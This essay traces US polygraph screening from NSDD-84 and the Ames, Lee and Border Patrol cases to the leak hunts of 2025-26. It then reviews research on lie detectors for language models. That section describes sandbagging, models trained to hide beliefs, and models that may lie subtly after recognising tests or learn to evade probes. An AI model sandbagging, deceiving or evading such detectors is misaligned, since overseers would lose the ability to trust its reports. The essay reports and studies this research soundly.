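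President Reagan tried to extend polygraph testing with National Security Decision Directive 84 (NSDD-84), which he signed in March 1983. It required every agency whose staff handled classified information to have rules allowing it to order polygraph tests in leak investigations and to impose "appropriate adverse consequences" on employees who refused. Willard, who chaired the group behind the directive, told Congress that the consequences could range from a letter of reprimand to dismissal. The administration's policy on screening, announced that October, also allowed agencies to deny a clearance or transfer someone for refusing a test.

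The directive allowed examiners to ask only about the leak and barred agencies from relying on the result to the exclusion of other evidence. Willard's group advised against "dragnet-type screening of a large number of suspects". It thought the test most useful when investigators had narrowed the field to a few people, one of whom was almost certainly guilty, and had no other way to resolve the case. Narrowing the field this way raises the base rate of guilt among those tested.

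Willard put the polygraph's accuracy at between 70 and 95 per cent, and closer to 95 for government examiners. He made the usual argument that the stakes are higher in real cases, and added that federal examiners were better trained than the students who gave the tests in some studies. He accepted that innocent people would sometimes fail, but pointed out that a spiteful neighbour can also mislead a background investigator. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that nobody had studied the polygraph in leak investigations, and that conclusions from criminal cases might not apply to them. It also thought that penalties for refusing could spoil the test, because examiners need people's cooperation. Someone angry at having no choice may react in ways nobody can interpret.

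In January 1982 the *Washington Post* reported what officials had said in a private meeting about the cost of Reagan's military build-up, and the Pentagon gave polygraph tests to those who had attended. John Tillson, a Pentagon manager, failed more than once and nearly lost his job. The reporter, George Wilson, then took the unusual step of telling the Defense Secretary that Tillson was not his source.

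Congress delayed changes to the Defense Department's polygraph rules until April 1984 to hold hearings. In early 1984 the administration suspended the polygraph provision of NSDD-84. Reagan tried again in late 1985 with a directive allowing random tests of officials with access to the most sensitive secrets. George Shultz, his secretary of state, said publicly that he would resign if the government told him it didn't trust him, and the White House backed down. Congress then let the Defense Department screen a limited number of people each year for spying and sabotage. The Pentagon's programme grew from that compromise, while much of the State Department remained outside routine testing.

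### Spies who passed and spies who failed

When Shultz objected, the CIA officer Aldrich Ames had been selling secrets to the Soviet Union since April 1985. His information led to the execution of several Soviet officials who had been working for the United States. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, and the FBI arrested him in 1994. Critics of the polygraph mention his case more than any other.

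Defenders of the polygraph argue that the CIA prepared its examiners badly, and official reviews after Ames's arrest made similar criticisms. Colleagues had noticed that Ames was living far beyond his salary, and an examiner who knew this could have asked sharper questions. That defence is plausible, but it means the test depends on investigators already suspecting the right person, while routine screening is supposed to find spies whom nobody suspects.

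The polygraph has also helped to catch spies. Sharon Scranage, a CIA clerk who had passed information to Ghana's government, failed a routine test in 1985 and then confessed. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer spying for Russia, showed signs of deception in routine tests in late 1995. The FBI investigated him, found unexplained money and suspicious travel, and arrested him in November 1996. His case is good evidence for screening because the tests led investigators to evidence that didn't depend on the polygraph.

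Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow from inside the FBI, on and off, for more than twenty years, and the bureau never gave him a polygraph test. After his arrest in 2001, it began testing many more of its staff. A test might have caught or deterred him, but Aldrich Ames spied from inside the CIA even though he knew the agency retested its officers.

Known spy cases cannot show how accurate polygraph screening is. They leave out spies who passed and were never caught, and loyal employees who failed rarely become news. The National Research Council reported that agencies did not collect screening results in a form suitable for measuring accuracy. It also found essentially no evidence on whether the polygraph adds anything to other checks.

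### The weapons scientists

In the late 1990s American officials suspected that China had obtained the design of a nuclear warhead, and investigators focused on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico. In December 1998 an examiner working for the Energy Department, which runs the laboratory, gave him a polygraph test and reported that he had passed. Officials who later reviewed the charts disagreed, and the FBI said he had failed a second test in February 1999. The department fired him in March.

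Prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear data but never with espionage. He spent about nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to a single count in September 2000. The judge apologised for the way the government had treated him. The polygraph didn't settle whether Lee was a spy, because officials read the same charts in opposite ways once their suspicions changed.

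Congress responded to the affair in 1999 by requiring polygraph tests for people in the department's most sensitive programmes. It later widened the requirement until it could have covered about 20,000 people. At public hearings in autumn 1999, scientists from Los Alamos and the other weapons laboratories, many of whom judged experimental evidence for a living, objected that the test had no sound scientific basis, that hundreds of loyal colleagues could fail, and that talented people would leave or never apply.

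Congress asked the Department of Energy for a new polygraph rule once the National Research Council had finished its review. The Council concluded that the department faced "an unacceptable choice" between wrongly judging too many loyal employees deceptive and leaving too many serious threats undetected. It worried about false alarms, which it illustrated with an example of ten spies among 10,000 employees. It also worried that officials who trusted the test too much would spend money on polygraphs that could have bought better security elsewhere.

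In April 2003 the Energy Department proposed to keep its polygraph programme largely unchanged. After criticism from senators, it said in September that it would cut the number of people subject to screening to about 4,500. A final rule in 2006 ended routine screening of applicants and staff. The department could still test people for particular reasons, such as unresolved questions about foreign contacts or a specific security incident, and it kept a smaller programme of random tests. It would not revoke someone's access because of a failed test alone.

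The scientists had advantages that few other government employees have and that Border Patrol applicants lack. They were hard to replace, they had senators from New Mexico and California to speak for them, and they could argue about error rates in public.

### Hiring at the border

Customs and Border Protection, which includes the Border Patrol, hired thousands of agents in the 2000s, and Congress feared that drug cartels were placing their own people among them. In the Anti-Border Corruption Act of 2010, Congress noted that 129 of the agency's officials had been arrested on corruption charges since 2003. Fewer than 15 per cent of applicants for law enforcement jobs had taken a polygraph test in 2009, and the agency had found about 60 per cent of those tested unsuitable. The Act gave the agency two years to start testing all such applicants.

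In January 2017 the Associated Press reported that about two in three applicants for border jobs were still failing the polygraph, more than double the average rate at eight other law enforcement agencies that supplied figures. One possible explanation is that border jobs attract many applicants with something to hide, and a cartel has more reason to infiltrate the Border Patrol than a city police force. Another is that examiners were failing honest people. Some applicants, including military veterans who had held clearances, described sessions lasting many hours in which the examiner repeatedly accused them of lying.

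If the test flagged 80 per cent of liars and 16 per cent of truthful people, a failure rate of 65 per cent would mean that about three-quarters of applicants were lying. Some applicants probably do lie about past drug use, but a share that high is hard to believe. More likely, the false positive rate was much higher than 16 per cent, or many of the "failures" were really admissions.

In 2017 the Homeland Security Department's inspector general found that Customs and Border Protection had continued polygraph tests on about 2,300 applicants who had already admitted to disqualifying conduct, such as serious crimes, in the interview before the test. He put the cost of these unnecessary tests at about $5 million.

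By then the Border Patrol had far fewer agents than Congress required. Congress allowed the agency to waive the polygraph for some veterans with clearances, and the agency tried a shorter test. Early figures showed more applicants passing, but a pass rate alone can't show whether the shorter test was fairer to honest people or easier for liars to pass.

By contrast, the Energy Department, the Defense Department and the FBI reported very few failures in their screening programmes, according to the National Research Council. This implies lenient cut-offs, so a scientist and a would-be border guard who gave equally honest answers could have had very different chances of passing.

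### The agencies' case

The agencies' strongest argument for the polygraph is that people reveal things during the examination that no other check finds. The NSA told the Office of Technology Assessment that it did not use the test to sort truth from deception. Its security officials cared most about the information people gave before and after the recording. A 1980 survey by a security committee under the director of the CIA concluded that the polygraph was the most productive technique in background investigations. But the committee did not say how it had chosen its cases, nobody independently checked them, and examiners had tested people only after a thorough investigation by other means. The CIA said that classified research supported its use of the polygraph, but the Office did not review that research.

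Useful as these admissions are, agencies rarely consider the harm done by relying on them. If an agency rejects an analyst who admits to having smoked cannabis twenty years ago and hires a less able candidate who kept quiet about doing the same, it has gained no security and has rewarded silence. Willard accepted such harms, saying that it was more important to keep out people who might endanger national security than to avoid unfairly rejecting some qualified candidates. His position is defensible for a small number of very sensitive jobs, provided that the test keeps out dangerous people at a higher rate than harmless ones.

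The second argument for screening is deterrence. Willard thought that employees who expected a test would be less likely to misbehave, and that unsuitable people wouldn't apply. This is plausible but almost impossible to measure, because nobody can count the people who decided against spying. Deterrence also depends on people believing that the test works, and a foreign intelligence service has good reason to tell its agents that the test won't catch them.

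Screening also deters conduct that the government has no reason to stop. The Council warned that tests could lower morale and discourage people with scarce skills from joining or staying. Some contractors with clearances told reporters for a 2025 article carried by Stars and Stripes that they would not speak to journalists at all, in case their next polygraph examiner asked about it, even though many of those conversations would have been lawful.

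### Leak investigations in 2025 and 2026

These contractors had reason to worry, because the second Trump administration had begun using the polygraph to find the sources of news stories. Officials confirmed some of the tests, but much of what is known comes from government employees who spoke to reporters anonymously.

In March 2025 the Defense Department said it would use polygraphs against leakers. In April an FBI spokesperson confirmed that the bureau had begun testing staff, on instructions from its director, Kash Patel, to identify the sources of leaks. The spokesperson said the leaks "involved potential damage to security protocols at the bureau" but gave no details. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2025), which follows threats to journalists, lists the tests among Patel's steps to intimidate leakers and news outlets.

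Taylor, Hesson and colleagues interviewed unnamed employees and former officials of the Department of Homeland Security for Reuters. Four employees said that managers had ordered polygraph tests on mere suspicion that staff might be talking to the press, and had told people they could be fired for refusing. After details of a March 2025 meeting reached the press, the department reportedly tested at least four of those present, including Cameron Hamilton, then acting head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The department confirmed less than these sources described. A spokesperson told Reuters that it was "unapologetic" about finding leakers and would pursue them whatever their rank.

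Polygraph tests reportedly had serious consequences even for people who didn't fail them. Two former officials said that FEMA had placed a member of its public affairs staff on paid leave after an inconclusive result. Another employee told Reuters that they had resigned rather than take a test, fearing a false accusation. If these accounts are accurate, the department was treating an inconclusive result as a reason for suspicion.

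Many of the leaks did not involve classified information. According to Taylor and colleagues, officials at the government's personnel office once tried to find out who had revealed a plan to hire a driver for agency directors. One official there joked that the office would have had to publish the information anyway to advertise the job. NSDD-84 had covered only classified information. Revealing unclassified information is generally not a crime, although an agency may still punish an employee for it.

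Some FBI polygraph tests reportedly covered more than leaks. In July 2025 *The New York Times*, citing unnamed people, reported that the bureau had asked senior employees during the tests whether they had said anything negative about Patel. The FBI has not confirmed this. If the report is true, the bureau was testing personal loyalty. Willard told Congress in 1983 that federal examiners must never ask about political beliefs, and this question would come close to doing so. It would also make a poor test, because most employees have complained about their boss at some time and would be nervous about denying it.

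In May 2026 unnamed sources told the news channel MS NOW that Patel had ordered polygraph tests of more than two dozen people, including current and former members of his security detail and information technology staff. Lyn (2026) reported that an FBI spokesman declined to comment on whether Patel had ordered the tests but denied a separate claim that Patel had been avoiding senior staff. Another source told MS NOW that the bureau had earlier tested dozens of agents after a story that Patel had asked for a gun.

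In August 2026 investigators gave polygraph tests to about 50 members of the Joint Staff, which helps the top US military officer coordinate operations and war plans. The investigators wanted to know who had told reporters that the war with Iran was running down American stocks of munitions, including long-range missiles and Patriot interceptors. Swan, Entous and Haberman based *Pentagon subjects 50 members of the joint staff to polygraph tests* on accounts from officials who had been briefed on the tests.

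The Pentagon has not confirmed the tests. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department doesn't comment on internal investigations but takes leaks of classified information extremely seriously, according to Hindustan Times' *Lie detectors, 50 officials and a leak hunt*. People familiar with the effort said it was also meant to discourage others from talking to reporters.

The examiners had one advantage over those who screen for unknown spies, because a question about munitions concerns a known event. Loving (2026) reported in *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* that investigators questioned both officers and civilians. But if exactly one of the 50 was the leaker, and the test flagged 80 per cent of liars and 16 per cent of truthful people, it would flag about eight innocent people, and anyone flagged would have only about a 9 per cent chance of being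 the leaker. The leaker may also not have been tested, since 1,500 to 2,000 people work for the Joint Staff.

According to the *New York Times* report, nobody in modern history had given mass polygraph tests to the senior ranks of the American military. But the Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1983 that the Defense Department had occasionally tested between about two dozen and 80 people over a single incident. At the time, FBI rules prohibited using the polygraph for dragnet screening of large numbers of suspects. Willard's group, which wanted more polygraph testing, also advised against such screening.

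In November 2026, Jordan Fox, chief of staff to Attorney General Todd Blanche, reportedly threatened the Justice Department's own political appointees with polygraph tests. According to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Daily Beast's *Trump DOJ’s Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists*, she called together appointees from the department's three leadership offices and told them that one of them was a leaker. She reportedly gave them 48 hours to confess and said they might otherwise have to take the tests. A department spokesperson, Emily Covington, defended the warning, saying that leaks about investigations could endanger the public and that putting people on notice was "precisely what a Chief of Staff should do".

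Like the bogus pipeline, the threat of a polygraph test works only on people who believe the machine can detect lies. An innocent appointee had nothing to admit within the 48 hours and could only wait to find out whether there would be a test.

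## Lie detectors for AI systems

A polygraph records pulse and sweating. The developer of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can instead record every number the model computes while writing an answer. Researchers want to use those numbers because the answers alone can mislead. For example, a model might sandbag, or deliberately fail, a test of whether it could help someone make a weapon, and its wrong answers would look just like those of a model that didn't know the right ones. The usual detector is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the recorded numbers.

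### Building a probe

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025.

The researchers start with about 200 short factual statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". They present each one as if the model had written it, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The words are the same both times, so any difference in the activations comes from the instruction. The researchers save the activations from one layer for every token except the last five. In the blue whale example, the saved tokens end before the word that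 makes the statement true or false ("largest" or "smallest"), so the classifier can't simply learn whether the statement is true.

They then fit a formula that gives each activation a weight. If **a** is the list of activations, **w** the list of weights and *c* a constant, the estimated probability of deception is:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(**w·a** + *c*))

Suppose there were only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and *c* was −1. Then **w·a** + *c* is 1.5, and the probability is about 82 per cent. Real models have thousands of activations in each layer, but the arithmetic is the same. The researchers score a whole reply by averaging over its tokens.

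The researchers then choose a cut-off, for instance by setting it so that the probe flags 1 per cent of ordinary replies to harmless requests. Finally, they test the probe on situations unlike the training statements. In one, a model plays a stock trader who has traded on a secret tip and must explain the trade to a manager.

Earlier detectors looked for falsehood instead of an intention to deceive. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier on the activations of a model as it read or wrote true and false statements. A few months later Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested this method and one other and found that both failed to generalise "in very basic ways". According to Natarajan and colleagues, the classifiers misjudged the negations of statements they had learned from. For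 example, a detector that had learned to accept "Paris is in France" might also accept "Paris is not in France".

*Truth is Universal* (2024) later reported better evidence that models encode truth in a form a simple classifier can read. But a perfect detector of falsehoods would still miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three models and found that some could reliably deceive with misleading statements that weren't false.

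### The probe that caught 96 per cent

Goldowsky-Dill's group trained its probe on simple facts, but it also detected much more elaborate deceptions. Its accuracy index was above 0.96 on tests such as insider trading and sandbagging, while the polygraph's median in laboratory studies was 0.86. In a role-playing test, the probe caught 96 per cent of deceptive replies with a cut-off meant to flag 1 per cent of ordinary replies.

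Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), researchers at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, later rebuilt the probe. They reported in *Did you lie?* that they could reproduce the 96 per cent only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The cut-off should have been based on the average score of each ordinary reply, but the code used the scores of individual tokens pooled from all the replies. With the cut-off based on the averages, the probe caught 73.2 per cent. The original researchers had warned that the results were very sensitive to how they set the cut-off.

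In November 2025 Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues published Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and deceptive replies in six kinds of situation. They measured the detectors' balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 0.5. Probes and detectors that ask the model follow-up questions scored close to 0.5 in many of the situations.

Natarajan and colleagues tested the standard probe on ten sets of replies, some of them from Liars' Bench, and found an average accuracy index of 0.689. On one set, in which a model under pressure contradicted facts it knew, the index was 0.374, so the probe usually rated the honest replies as more deceptive than the lies. Yet probes trained on examples from the same set as the test replies scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The activations therefore contain the information needed to tell lies from honest replies,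 but a probe trained on one kind of lie often fails on another.

The researchers also tried many different pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. The best single probe averaged 0.721, and picking the best probe for each set afterwards raised the average to 0.797. They recommended that organisations build probes for the particular deception they fear, which an auditor looking for an unknown kind of deception can't do. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) similarly found that the layer that worked best changed from one kind of lie to another.

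### Lying on request

Most volunteers in brain-scan studies of lying lied because a researcher told them to, and most models in lie-detection research also lie on instruction. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) gives the example "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" A model that answers "Sydney" hasn't misled anyone, because the person asking requested a false answer.

Cooney and colleagues compared instructed lies with lies that came from training. For the instructed lies, they asked a model trivia questions that it could answer correctly, with one of 64 prompts that led it to lie or one of 64 that encouraged honesty. For the trained lies, they made 13 modified models, each with a hidden belief or habit that it would deny. One model had learned that its user was a woman. When it translated a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it used feminine endings, but when asked directly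 about the user's gender, it replied that it had no information.

Researchers tested three detectors that use a model's activations or the probabilities it assigns to its answers. The first was the 2025 probe, and the second was a probe that reads the activations when the model answers "Did you lie?" The third asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and looks for a pattern in how strongly the model leans towards yes or no.

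| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Accuracy index, instructed lies | Accuracy index, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On trained lies, the 2025 probe still scored a lie above an honest reply about three times in four. But its cut-off had been set using ordinary replies and was wrong for these, so it separated lies from honest replies hardly better than guessing would. A company that used the probe on a new kind of lie would have no labelled examples for correcting the cut-off.

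Across 31 models of very different sizes, the detectors were generally better at catching instructed lies in more capable models, which suggests that these lies may become easier to detect as models improve. Nobody has yet shown that this is also true of trained lies.

A fourth detector was another AI model, which read the first model's written reasoning as well as its answer. It scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but Cooney and colleagues had kept only training examples whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief, so they had selected for lies that this kind of detector could catch. They acknowledged this bias. Polygraph studies that rely on confessions have a similar problem, because the evidence of guilt depends partly on the method being tested.

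### What a model believes

A polygraph researcher who has a volunteer steal a ring knows when the volunteer is lying about it. It is harder to know when a language model is lying, because lying requires a belief and researchers disagree about whether models have any. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) asks a model about a fact in several ways and treats consistent answers as a belief. If the model contradicts that belief under pressure, the benchmark counts the answer as a lie.

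Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argued that labels marking an AI's responses as honest or deceptive are often unreliable. All three worked at Google DeepMind, and Chughtai had also worked on a 2025 probe for detecting deception. The paper focused on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be more like an opossum playing dead, which deceives predators but probably doesn't plan to.

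Role-play is another difficulty. In one test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent who had to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini assured him that the documents were safe, but it also described its own "ramrod straight" posture, as a novelist might. When researchers asked who had probably written prompts like this one, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher. An actor who lies on stage isn't deceiving the audience, and Gemini may not have been deceiving anyone either.

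Instructions may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, they struggled to make it say otherwise. If the instruction changed Gemini's belief about its identity, its claim to be Qwen was an honest mistake, but a benchmark that compared the claim with Gemini's usual answer would still label it a lie.

Some labels are wrong simply because the answer key is wrong. In one part of Liars' Bench, the user tells the model that a correct answer to a biology question will help build a weapon, and a wrong answer is labelled a lie. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key. It disagreed with the key for 34 per cent of the replies labelled as lies and 13 per cent of those labelled honest. The checking model may have made mistakes too, but labels this doubtful limit how well any detector can score.

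Asking a model directly doesn't solve the problem. Meta's unmodified Llama 3.3 70B wrongly answered yes to four of 22 questions about hidden goals and training, including "Do you have a hidden objective?" Some of the models in the Liars' Bench and auditing experiments were modified versions of this model. Peter Reilly, unlike Llama, confessed under pressure, but in both cases an admission was poor evidence of what had happened.

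Smith and colleagues also explained why animals can be easier to study. Biologists know that a dog wants food, so they can infer what it believes from where it looks. With a language model, researchers are unsure about both its goals and its beliefs. Smith and colleagues thought the problem was solvable and suggested studying models that act as well as talk, since a model's actions can contradict its statements. Their five proposed workarounds, including training a known belief into a model, would reduce the uncertainty but not remove it.

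### Testing a model for recognition

The concealed information test avoids some of these problems because it looks for recognition rather than a lie. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts it to multiple-choice questions. The method starts with questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, and records the model's activations at the end of each option. For each question, it subtracts the average activations for the wrong options from those for the right one, then averages these differences over all the questions to produce a list of weights. On a new question, it uses the weights to score the activations for each option, and takes the highest-scoring option to be the one the model recognises.

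Dingeto instructed eight models to answer contrary to what they knew. The method still identified the correct option with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.25 for guessing. On questions the models didn't know, it scored 0.28 to 0.40. The method also distinguished concealed knowledge from removed knowledge. When researchers trained dangerous knowledge out of a model, the score fell to about the level for unknown questions, but it stayed high when they trained a model to conceal what it knew.

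A high score on such tests can be misleading. In one control, a simpler probe scored 0.985 by detecting which answer the model was going to give, but it fell to chance when Dingeto tested whether it could find the answer the model was hiding. The brain-scan classifier failed in a similar way, because it had learned to detect selfishness instead of lying.

An auditor can also write thousands of questions for a model, whereas Israeli police examiners averaged about two per suspect. The method tests only knowledge and can't show whether a model has a hidden goal. Dingeto warned that a model trained to evade the test could defeat it.

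### One hundred lies in a million replies

Suppose a company's model writes a million replies in a day and 100 of them are lies. By the corrected figure, the 2025 probe catches 73.2 per cent of lies while flagging 1 per cent of honest replies. It would catch about 73 of the lies but also flag 9,999 honest replies, so only about one flagged reply in 138 would be a lie. With the original figure of 96 per cent, it would still be only about one in 105.

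In this example, a flag from the probe multiplies the odds that a reply is a lie by 73, compared with five for the polygraph in the National Research Council's example. But lies are so rare that most flagged replies would still be honest. For half of the flagged replies to be lies, the probe would have to flag fewer than one honest reply in 13,000.

The 1 per cent figure may also be too low, because it was measured on ordinary requests. Natarajan and colleagues noted that these probes often flag harmless fiction and role-playing. If a tenth of the replies were fiction and the probe flagged a fifth of those, there would be about 29,000 false alarms.

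The company could send the flagged replies to a second AI model, which is far cheaper than having investigators examine the lives of 1,606 employees. If the second model cleared 95 per cent of the false alarms and kept 80 per cent of the lies, about 58 lies would remain among roughly 560 flags, few enough for people to review. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two detectors make different mistakes. The second model might also miss the most skilful lies.

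Cooney and colleagues thought it plausible that lie detectors will be one useful tool among several. They considered it well out of reach for detectors to support claims about a model's beliefs with at least 95 per cent confidence, for example the claim that a model does not believe it has a particular goal.

### Access, repetition and evasion

A developer can examine a model far more closely than a polygraph examiner can examine a suspect. The developer can see all of the model's activations, including those from the moment of the supposed lie, while Lorne Semrau's brain scans took place years after his billing decisions. Outside auditors may see much less. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) used lie detection to study how the information an auditor receives affects the result.

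Researchers can also run a model repeatedly from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a person. Repeating an identical conversation adds little, because it would normally produce the same false alarm, but researchers can change one detail and see what happens. Dingeto, for example, altered the activations to make a wrong option look recognised, and the model then chose that option 18.9 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent after random changes. This is better evidence that the signal affects the answer than any correlation in a polygraph chart.

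No one has shown that a model fears an examiner, so AI systems may have no equivalent of the frightened innocent suspect. But a model may recognise a test, as Gemini apparently did. Cooney and colleagues warned that a capable model might then make its lies easy to detect during testing and lie more subtly in normal use. Nobody seems to have studied this behaviour with lie detectors.

Training creates a problem that human examiners don't have. Developers adjust a model thousands of times, and if they reward it for passing a lie detector, it may learn either to be honest or to evade the detector. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave reported both outcomes in 2025. In other experiments, which Dingeto summarised, researchers altered a model's activations so that probes caught none of its harmful behaviour, although the behaviour continued. Developers who want a detector to remain informative therefore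 have reason not to use its results in training.

### Inspection without consent

Developers read a model's activations without asking its permission. This would raise a question of consent if the model had interests, and some philosophers think AI systems may soon have them. In *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims noted that some safety measures would raise ethical questions about surveillance, deception and constraint if people used them on humans or animals. They concluded that there was a moderately strong tension between safety and welfare. *AI Welfare Risks* likewise argues that reward-based training and restrictions on behaviour could harm systems that have welfare.

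Neither argument is specifically about probes, but both can be extended to them. The first reason to inspect a system without permission is that a dangerous system that hides its goals may leave no other evidence. Reading activations is also a mild intervention because it changes nothing in the model, whereas a failed polygraph test can lead to hours of interrogation.

An AI system's consent to inspection would also mean little at present, because its developer could have trained it to say yes, and a system with something to hide would have reason to refuse. Inspection might benefit an AI system if a reliable probe could confirm that its report of distress was sincere. Carl Shulman, a researcher quoted in *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact*, suggested that a takeover by AI systems could be worse for AI welfare too, which would give those systems an interest in human oversight.

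There is a case for limiting the use of probes on AI systems even if the probes are accurate. The American Civil Liberties Union opposed workplace polygraphs even if they worked, and India's Supreme Court objected that brain tests extract what a person knows. If an AI system had an interest in privacy, a more accurate probe would invade its privacy more. The consequences of an inspection may matter more than the inspection itself, because a false alarm could lead a developer to retrain or delete the system. In some experiments, researchers train a model to keep a secret and then press it to confess, which is also troubling.

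On current evidence, the case for reading an AI system's activations without its permission is stronger than the case against, because the possible harm to the system is slight and uncertain, while the possible danger from a deceptive system is serious. The argument is weaker for altering or deleting a system. A rule against doing either on the basis of a probe's result alone would reduce safety only slightly, and given the error rates above, it would be sensible even if no AI system had any interests.

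People have legal rights that AI systems lack, such as the right to refuse a test, consult a lawyer or appeal against the loss of a security clearance. MINT Research's *AI Welfare* notes that digital minds are almost entirely absent from major governance frameworks and that some American states have already banned legal personhood for AI. Even a right to silence would protect a model very little, because a probe can read its activations whether or not it answers.
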